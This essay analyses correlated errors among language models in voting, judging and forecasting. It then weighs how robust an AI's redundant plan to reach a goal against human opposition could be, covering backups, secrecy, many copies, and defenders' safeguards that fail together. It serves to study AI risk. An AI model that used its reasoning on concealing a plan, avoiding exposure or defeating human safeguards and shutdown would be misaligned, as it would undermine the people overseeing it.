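Using several models should help if each misjudges different questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the one-third expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. Among 349 models on another set of questions, the match rate was 42%, compared with 13% expected from random picks.

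Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even across different companies and architectures. As models improve, a second model checking the first may therefore have fewer mistakes to catch but catch a smaller proportion of them. However, the comparison with random choice probably overstates the problem. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even two people who had never met would choose the same wrong option more than a third of the time when both were wrong.

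AI models also make correlated errors when forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus to three models from different companies (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro). Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By the formula for copies, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, which would make three people equivalent to between 1.9 and 2.5.

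Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), which partly explains the correlation of 0.77. Two forecasters who answer 50% to everything have perfectly correlated errors, because both miss each outcome by the same amount. Some of the correlation therefore comes from events that were hard to predict rather than from a bias the models share. The human figures come from other research, so the comparison is rough, and all three models are now old.

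*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 newer models on 305 multiple-choice questions and combined their answers by majority vote. The vote scored 0.843, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905. Models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

The majority vote outscored 11 of the 15 models and was well above their average of 0.746, so Manrique and colleagues go too far in concluding that voting does not help. Voting is useful to someone who doesn't know which model is best, as it would have been for a developer choosing among the coding agents in the repeated Knight–Leveson experiment. If the best model is known, voting is a poor choice because each weak model's vote counts as much as the best model's.

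At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. Manrique and colleagues infer that the group "knows" the answer but voting can't extract it. However, 15 independent random guesses among four options would include the right answer 98.7% of the time, so the figure is weak evidence that the models had knowledge a better voting rule could use.

### Choosing models that differ

When Fortuna and Bertalanič combined five models of similar accuracy, the mixed team's error was 6.6% lower than the average for teams made up of copies of just one of them. This reduction is several times the gain from adding copies. But none of 4,928 mixtures significantly outperformed a team of copies of the most accurate model. Differences in accuracy between the models outweighed the benefit of mixing them, as the formulas for mixed pairs of programs predict when one method is much worse than the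 other.

A developer might do better by giving the models unequal weights than by taking a plain average. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) asked 15 models to estimate the probability of events from a prediction market. He used a statistical procedure to fit a weight for each model on 160 questions, then tested the weighted combination on 94 later questions whose outcomes could not have been in the models' training data. The weighted combination had a Brier score of 0.241, compared with 0.313 for the plain average. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better.

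The procedure gave more weight to models with unusual errors, while a model's accuracy had almost no effect on its weight. Nine models received negative weights, so a high forecast from one of them lowered the combined forecast. This can work because subtracting one forecast from another cancels a bias they share. A simple formula based on the difference between Gemini Pro's and Claude Haiku's forecasts scored 0.243, almost as well as the weighted combination of all 15 models.

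These gains are less impressive than they look, because answering 50% to every question would score 0.25. The two-model formula can only produce forecasts between 27% and 73%, so part of its advantage may come from avoiding extreme answers. The weighted combination also outperformed the plain average on only 46 of the 94 questions, so a few large improvements account for the result. Douven provides good evidence that unusual errors can be useful, but not that combining these models produces good forecasts.

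A developer choosing a diverse set of models needs to know which differences matter. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared the text that 38 models wrote in response to 100 open-ended prompts. Tieman and Markou measured similarity with a compression program, which can store two texts in less space together than separately if they share patterns. They then checked how often each pair of models gave the same wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks, adjusting for how common each wrong answer was among the other models.

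Pairs whose text had fewer patterns in common also shared fewer mistakes. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, shared failures fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the least similar. Differences in meaning had almost no effect. The pairs most similar in meaning scored 0.141, and the least similar scored 0.139. After the researchers accounted for meaning and accuracy, the relationship with text patterns was in the same direction on all ten benchmarks, but it was statistically clear on only four.

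The method could help a developer who has no answer key choose models, much as Airbus's hardware teams agreed to use different components. But Tieman and Markou studied pairs of models and did not test whether groups chosen this way vote more accurately. Even the least similar pairs shared more mistakes than chance would produce.

### Tasks without an answer key

In multiple-choice tests and the Towers of Hanoi, a program can count votes by checking whether answers are identical. But two good legal opinions or designs will rarely match word for word, so Meyerson and colleagues suggest that another language model could judge whether they agree.

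A model that judges other models can share their mistakes. Kim and colleagues tested this by using one model's answers to grade the others. The judge overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company, because it marked an answer right whenever it had made the same error. It also underestimated stronger models, because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had missed. An AI reviewer is therefore a weaker layer of defense than one would expect from its accuracy alone.

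Tests and proof checkers offer a more independent kind of review. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik analyze systems in which some agents judge individual steps and others check whether groups of steps fit together. Their example is a four-step proof with an arithmetic error in the third step. A passed check clears every step it covers, but a failed check identifies the faulty step only after the other steps it covers have been cleared. Some groups of steps can remain unresolved no matter how many rounds the agents run, and Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik show how adding checks in the right places can resolve them.

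The theory assumes that an agent or a check may fail to answer but never gives a wrong answer. It leaves out correlated failures and confident mistakes, which are the main problem in the experiments on voting. For example, a faulty program can pass its tests if nobody wrote a test for the fault.

Models also seem to be less reliable when they have to write an answer instead of choosing one. In the Colombian study, Manrique and colleagues gave the models 737 questions that required written answers. No model's average score for correctness exceeded 0.45 out of 1, and only about half of the legal rules that the models cited were correct. The written questions differed from the multiple-choice ones and were scored more strictly, so the scores aren't directly comparable. The researchers held a vote only on the multiple-choice questions.

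None of these experiments tested voting on a long real-world task without an answer key, or on a plan whose success depends on how other people respond. MAKER's puzzle was long, but its rules never changed, and the strategy in the prompt determined one right move for every position. In a project that lasts for weeks, an early misunderstanding may affect every later step, and voting on each step would not reveal it if all the voters shared it. Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether important problems can be divided into steps simple enough for their method, and which kinds of task will be hardest to handle this way.

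## How robust an over-engineered plan by an AI could be

A capable AI pursuing a large goal that people try to stop it from reaching could take the same precautions as a careful engineer. It could hold spare resources, prepare a second way to carry out each step, and keep alternative routes open. Nobody has watched such a plan run from start to finish, so the evidence on whether these precautions could make it reliable consists of published arguments and comparisons with engineering. Most of the arguments assume that the AI has such a goal and address only whether it would succeed.

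Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, treat this kind of preparation as a form of power. If two people take a bus to the airport and it breaks down, the one with money for a taxi can still get there, while the other is stranded. They expect any AI that plans toward a distant goal to seek such robustness. Their example also contains a common-cause failure, although they don't use the term. Heavy traffic delays both buses and taxis, so the taxi money doesn't help then. A train depends on the track instead of the road, so a traveler whose train breaks down can still take a taxi.

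### Engineering methods in a plan

Each engineering method has a counterpart in planning, but engineers usually know things about their structures that a planner may not know about a plan. The table's comparison is an inference from engineering practice, not a result of research on AI.

| Engineering method | Counterpart in a plan | What the planner may lack |
|---|---|---|
| Safety factor | More time, money or computing power than the plan should need | A known greatest load |
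| Redundancy | A second attempt at a step, or a second agent to carry it out | Evidence that the two fail independently |
| Design diversity | A different means of achieving the same step | Knowledge of which differences matter |
| Defense in depth | Fallbacks for when a step fails | A chance to test and repair the fallbacks |

Engineers work out the greatest load on an airliner's wing beforehand, and building a stronger wing doesn't make gusts stronger. An AI that gathers twice the resources it expects to need, however, may attract more attention and opposition from people, so its real safety factor could be well below two.

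An AI can't fully test a plan that can happen only once, the way Airbus tested an A380 wing by breaking it. Space probes have a similar problem, as Adler explains in his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Builders can only approximate the conditions in the atmosphere of Mars until a probe enters it, and an error in what they expected may have destroyed the Mars Polar Lander. A space agency can at least pay for another mission after a failure. Yudkowsky and Soares use the comparison to argue that people may get only one chance to control a very capable AI, but an AI with a one-time plan would face the same difficulty.

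A new plan also has no service record, and even the long record on diesel generators left the risk of four failing at once very uncertain. Repair may be impossible too. A plan that has used up its spare resources is as vulnerable as the Lusaka 707 was once its backup was carrying the load.

These limits don't apply equally to every step. An AI can rehearse a piece of software or a calculation as often as needed, but it is harder to rehearse how the steps fit together and how people will respond.

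### A plan with twenty steps

The earlier formulas show how much reliability duplicate steps could add. Suppose a plan has twenty steps, all of which must succeed, and each has a 0.95 probability of success. The plan then works with a probability of 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36.

If each step has a backup that fails independently, the step and its backup both fail with a probability of 0.05², or 0.0025, and the plan succeeds with a probability of 0.9975²⁰, or 0.95. If a fifth of each step's failure probability comes from causes that also disable its backup, the pair fails with a probability of about 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.04² = 0.0116, and the plan's chance of success falls to 0.79. Adding more backups can't raise it above 0.82, but halving the shared fraction to a tenth raises it to 0.87 with only one backup per step.

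The steps may also all depend on a single assumption, for example about how quickly people will react. If the plan can't work unless this assumption is true, and there is a 10% chance that it is false, the chance of success is at most 90%, whatever else the planner duplicates.

| Backups | Chance of success | With a 10% chance that a key assumption is false |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| One per step, independent | 0.95 | 0.86 |
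| One per step, a fifth of failures shared | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Unlimited, a fifth of failures shared | 0.82 | 0.74 |

All of these probabilities are invented, and only the comparisons between them matter. A planner could prepare a second plan, but this would help less than a backup for each step. If twenty-step plans each have an independent 0.36 chance of working, two plans give a 0.59 chance that at least one works, and five give 0.89. Backing up each step is more efficient because a failure means replacing only that step, not the whole plan.

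Backups work only if the planner notices each failure in time and the failure doesn't spoil the rest of the plan, which is the planning equivalent of coverage. If one in ten step failures ends the whole plan before the backup can take over, the chance of success with independent backups falls from 0.95 to 0.86.

### Is it right to multiply the steps?

In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky objects to estimates that list many stages and multiply their probabilities. His example is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast, which gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump a 50% chance at each. After Trump had passed four, the same reasoning implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

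Yudkowsky's first criticism is that people forget to update. The probability for a late stage should assume that all the earlier ones have succeeded, which would be evidence that the candidate, or the AI, is more capable than expected. Suppose an AI is equally likely to have a success rate of 99% or 91% per step. The average is still 95%, but the chance of completing all twenty steps is 48% instead of 36%. If the AI has already completed ten, its chance of completing the rest is 75%, but using 95% per step would give only 60%.

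The second criticism is that some of the listed stages may not be necessary, because there may be a way around them. Third, people tend to give middling probabilities to each stage, so a skeptic can make almost anything look unlikely by adding stages. The estimate for the twenty-step plan has the same weakness. If someone describes the same plan as forty steps and still gives each a probability of 0.95, the overall probability falls from 0.36 to 0.13. If each of the twenty steps instead has a probability of 0.999, the overall probability is 0.98.

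Yudkowsky also called an estimate by the blogger Jeff Kaufman an especially bad case. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (jefftk) accepted that people can misuse the method but defended his own use of it. A reader of Yudkowsky's post quoted a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, who remembered the top forecasters using the method all the time. Multiplying the stage probabilities is correct if each is conditional on the earlier stages succeeding and every stage is necessary, so the dispute is about how often people get those inputs right.

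Political scientists had a similar dispute about government programs. Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky multiplied the chances of the many approvals a program needs and got a result so low that it seemed paradoxical for any federal program to succeed. Alexander (1989) replied in *Improbable Implementation* that this conclusion depended on the model's assumptions, that the probabilities had no empirical basis, and that the model fitted only one special case. The 0.95 in the twenty-step plan has no empirical basis either, so the plan's low chance of success without backups isn't evidence that long plans usually fail.

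People can make the opposite mistake with lists of alternative routes. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that if someone slightly overestimates the probability of each of many ways an event could happen, the total becomes far too large. If ten independent routes each have a 3% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 26%. Someone who gives each route a 10% chance will calculate 65% instead. The essay adds that people seldom write out this calculation and more often just call the case "disjunctive", which hides the overestimate.

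### The case for a very robust plan

An AI's position could be strong because there are many copies of it. Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, notes that training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it. Using estimates by Ajeya Cotra, he calculates that whoever trained the first human-level system could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than 1,000 times the workforce of Intel or Google, and equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to pay for more computers. He argues that such a population would be dangerous even if no copy were more intelligent than a skilled person.

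Karnofsky also expects the AIs to have redundancy, in the form of several ways to secure places to run, which they could combine. He agrees that people could make things harder for them by switching off the servers. In reply to people who expect a warning, he says that revolutions also give some warning but still start quickly once the participants see a chance to succeed together. He also doubts that AIs controlled by different people would restrain one another, since they might cooperate against people.

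Karnofsky asks readers to assume that AI systems consistently coordinate to overthrow humanity, and considers what would follow. If the cost estimates hold, his figures show that the labor could be available, but they don't show that the copies would all work on one plan. *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization before it could be dangerous?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that AI populations can grow in minutes instead of centuries, but acknowledges that the AI fleets of its time were not all working in harmony.

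An AI might also learn quickly enough to need few rehearsals. *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 essay by Yudkowsky, argues that a system much smarter than people could learn from much less evidence. In theory, one bit, such as the answer to a yes-or-no question, can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability, so twenty ideal questions could pick out one of a million equally likely possibilities. This answers the objection that an AI would need as many trials as a person. But the questions must be about the real situation, and some of the answers may become available only after the plan has started.

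Correcting errors along the way could make up for imperfect foresight, much as voting on each move removed errors from the solution to the million-move Towers of Hanoi puzzle. In the twenty-step plan, if a failed step can be tried again under the same conditions and the attempts are independent, allowing up to two retries per step raises the plan's chance of success from 0.36 to 0.998. Few one-time actions against an opponent would allow such retries, because a failed attempt changes what the opponent knows.

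The most general form of the argument is that an AI could have many advantages and need only one. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, lists several advantages, including speed and mathematical ability, that would each be enough for an AI to quickly outperform people in science and engineering. But an AI that is better at science might still fail to carry out a plan against resistance. The argument also assumes, for every advantage, that intellectual ability converts readily into control over events, so if that assumption is wrong, the argument fails for all of them at once.

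### Shared errors, exposure and opponents

Large numbers of copies can do more work and replace one another when hardware fails, but the voting experiments showed that they provide few independent opinions. Several hundred million copies could therefore carry out a mistaken plan efficiently. The newest models may share fewer errors than those in the experiments, but if all the copies misjudge how people will respond, adding more copies won't correct the error.

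Someone also has to coordinate the duplicates, a problem that delayed the first Shuttle launch. Copies of an AI might have less trouble, since they can exchange messages quickly and start from the same information. But the more information they share, the more likely they are to share a false belief.

In a plan that depends on secrecy, each extra part may expose the plan. This resembles Sagan's point that each added guard may be a traitor. The twenty-step example can easily include this risk, assuming that the planner must prepare every backup in advance, that the backups fail independently, and that each prepared part has the same small chance of exposing the plan and ending it.

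| Ways to carry out each step | Parts | Success if each part has a 0.1% chance of exposing the plan | Success if each has a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 40 | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 60 | 0.94 | 0.55 |

The second set of backups makes the plan worse if the chance of exposure per part is 1%, but still helps slightly if it is 0.1%. As with coverage, the best number of backups depends on a quantity that is very hard to measure. A planner that starts a backup only when it needs one would expose less, but it would be relying on an untested backup.

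The largest difference from ordinary engineering is that an AI's plan can have an opponent. A storm would break the one pipe that all the pumps share only by chance, but people who know about a plan can look for whatever its routes have in common. Suppose there are three routes, each with an independent 70% chance of working. The probability that at least one works is 0.97. If all three depend on something that has a 5% chance of failing by accident, the probability is 0.92. If an opponent also has a 50% chance of finding and removing it, the probability falls to 0.46. An estimate of common-cause failures based on accidents would miss most of this risk.

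Karnofsky himself identifies one such weakness, which is that people who realized early on what was happening could greatly reduce the number of AIs by shutting down the few areas where most of the servers are. He thinks the AIs would therefore wait until they had secured other places. Levinstein and Rushing add that an AI with no body, which depends on electricity and the internet, might find a takeover much harder or prefer a simpler way to its goal. These dependencies help defenders only if someone discovers the plan, agrees that it is a threat and acts in time. Shutting off electricity or the internet would also harm the people who depend on them.

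### Friction and the limits of prediction

Even without a weakness to exploit, events may not follow the plan. Levinstein and Rushing cite the Prussian general Helmuth von Moltke's remark that no plan survives contact with the enemy. They describe war as chaotic, meaning that small disturbances can change the outcome dramatically. They see this as a reason for slack and redundancy, since a commander who can't foresee a defeat can still keep enough in reserve to recover from it.

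Heninger and Johnson argue in *Superintelligence is not omniscience* (2023) that chaos limits what any intelligence can predict. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially, so a slightly wrong measurement soon makes a forecast useless. Weather forecasts, for example, lose their value after about ten days. Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain probably makes some important aspects of human behavior unpredictable too, which might make people harder to manipulate over long periods. They acknowledge that nobody has fully settled whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic.

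Pinball illustrates the limit on prediction. The uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a round bumper. A player who measured the starting position a million times more precisely could predict fewer than nine additional collisions, because 5⁹ is about two million. Greater intelligence might help the player measure and calculate better, but predicting each further collision would require another fivefold improvement in precision.

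The main reply is that a good player doesn't need to predict the ball that far ahead. A reader of *You can't predict a game of pinball* argues that only a fool gets into situations that require genius when avoiding them would give the same result. Others made the same point about weather, which people handle partly by forecasting it better and partly by preparing for whatever comes. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* adds that the argument would also rule out human planning, yet people carry out plans in a chaotic world. It gives the example of a double pendulum, which swings chaotically unless a rapid vibration holds it upright.

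This reply refutes the claim that chaos makes large plans impossible. Heninger and Johnson don't make that claim, and they accept that an AI could still predict the statistics of many chaotic systems. But another reader pointed out that this kind of control takes constant intervention, so if the AI loses contact with the system, the system drifts away from the AI's goal. A second reader observed that other people and machines are also correcting the system, and with faster feedback they may cancel the AI's influence even if they are much less intelligent.

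For a plan that faces resistance, the ability to keep observing and correcting may matter more than the number of backups. This is an inference from the exchange about chaos and from the engineering record, in which inspection and repair often decided whether redundancy worked. An AI that kept good access to information could recover from many surprises, but one that lost it would have to rely on preparations made for a situation that had since changed.

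A robust plan might also avoid the conflict altogether. Levinstein and Rushing imagine an AI whose goal is to calculate the digits of π. It might do better to keep a healthy economy producing and improving chips than to seize chip factories. Hansson's inherently safe design follows the same logic, since removing a hazard is often better than guarding against it. Levinstein and Rushing still think an AI might make a dangerous bid for resources, particularly if it sees people as a threat to its survival, and they estimate a 25% chance of an existential threat from power-seeking AI. Their conclusion depends on the AI's goal, which they say nobody can yet predict well.

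### The same arithmetic for human defenses

People who try to prevent such a plan also depend on long chains and on backups that may share a weakness. Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, calls the danger disjunctive because people have to get many things right and a failure in any one could be enough for disaster, not because an AI has many routes to success. He lists more than a dozen conditions, covering the state of the world, the technical work of making AI safe, and the conduct of the organizations that build it. He put the chance of disaster above 90%.

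Soares expected readers to accuse him of committing the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse, making disaster look likely by multiplying the chances of everything that has to go right as if they were independent. He agrees that the conditions are correlated, since people who are competent at one are more likely to be competent at the rest. For example, ten independent conditions with a 70% chance each would all hold only 3% of the time. But if there is an even chance that people are competent enough to meet each condition 95% of the time, and otherwise they meet each only 45% of the time, the average is still 70% and all ten hold 30% of the time. Soares remains pessimistic because he sees little sign of that competence, and he cites the US government's response to COVID-19. His conclusion therefore depends more on this judgment than on the number of conditions.

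A reader called titotal objected that Soares had left out the premise that an early AI with bad goals would defeat humanity. Rob Bensinger, who helped edit the essay, replied that human reasoning is poor compared with what is possible. He cited AlphaGo Zero, an AI system that surpassed centuries of human skill at the board game Go after about three days of playing against itself. The example is good evidence that an AI can exceed people by a wide margin in a short time. However, Go has fixed rules and allows unlimited practice, conditions that a one-time plan in the world may lack. According to a Lawfare review, Yudkowsky and Soares's book doesn't settle whether a misaligned AI would succeed.

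Layers of defense, like layers of a plan, can fail together from a shared cause. Suppose four safeguards each miss a dangerous plan 20% of the time. If they miss independently, the probability that all four miss it is 0.0016. If a fifth of each safeguard's misses come from a cause that affects them all, the probability is about 0.04, 25 times as high. This could happen if the safeguards are AI reviewers that tend to miss the same errors as the AI they are checking. The defenders can't fully test their safeguards against a real dangerous plan either.

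Some defenses also interfere with each other. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) says that restricting access to advanced AI may reduce some risks but worsen others, such as the concentration of power. Wider access may do the reverse, and the paper considers neither extreme likely to turn out well. In *The Three Filters*, Amadori argues that almost every plan for surviving superintelligent AI leads to war, extinction or permanent dictatorship. Amadori works for ControlAI, an organization that campaigns on these risks, and the argument is open to Yudkowsky's objection if it treats the three dangers as independent. A plan with an independent 50% chance of avoiding each danger would avoid all three only 12.5% of the time, but a government capable of avoiding one might well be better at avoiding the others.

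The chance of stopping every attempt also falls as the number of attempts grows. If defenders have a 0.95 probability of stopping each attempt, and the attempts are independent, their probability of stopping all twenty is only 0.36, the same figure as for the plan without backups. In practice, people may strengthen their defenses after a failed attempt, as airlines and regulators did after accidents, or the next AI may learn from it what to avoid.
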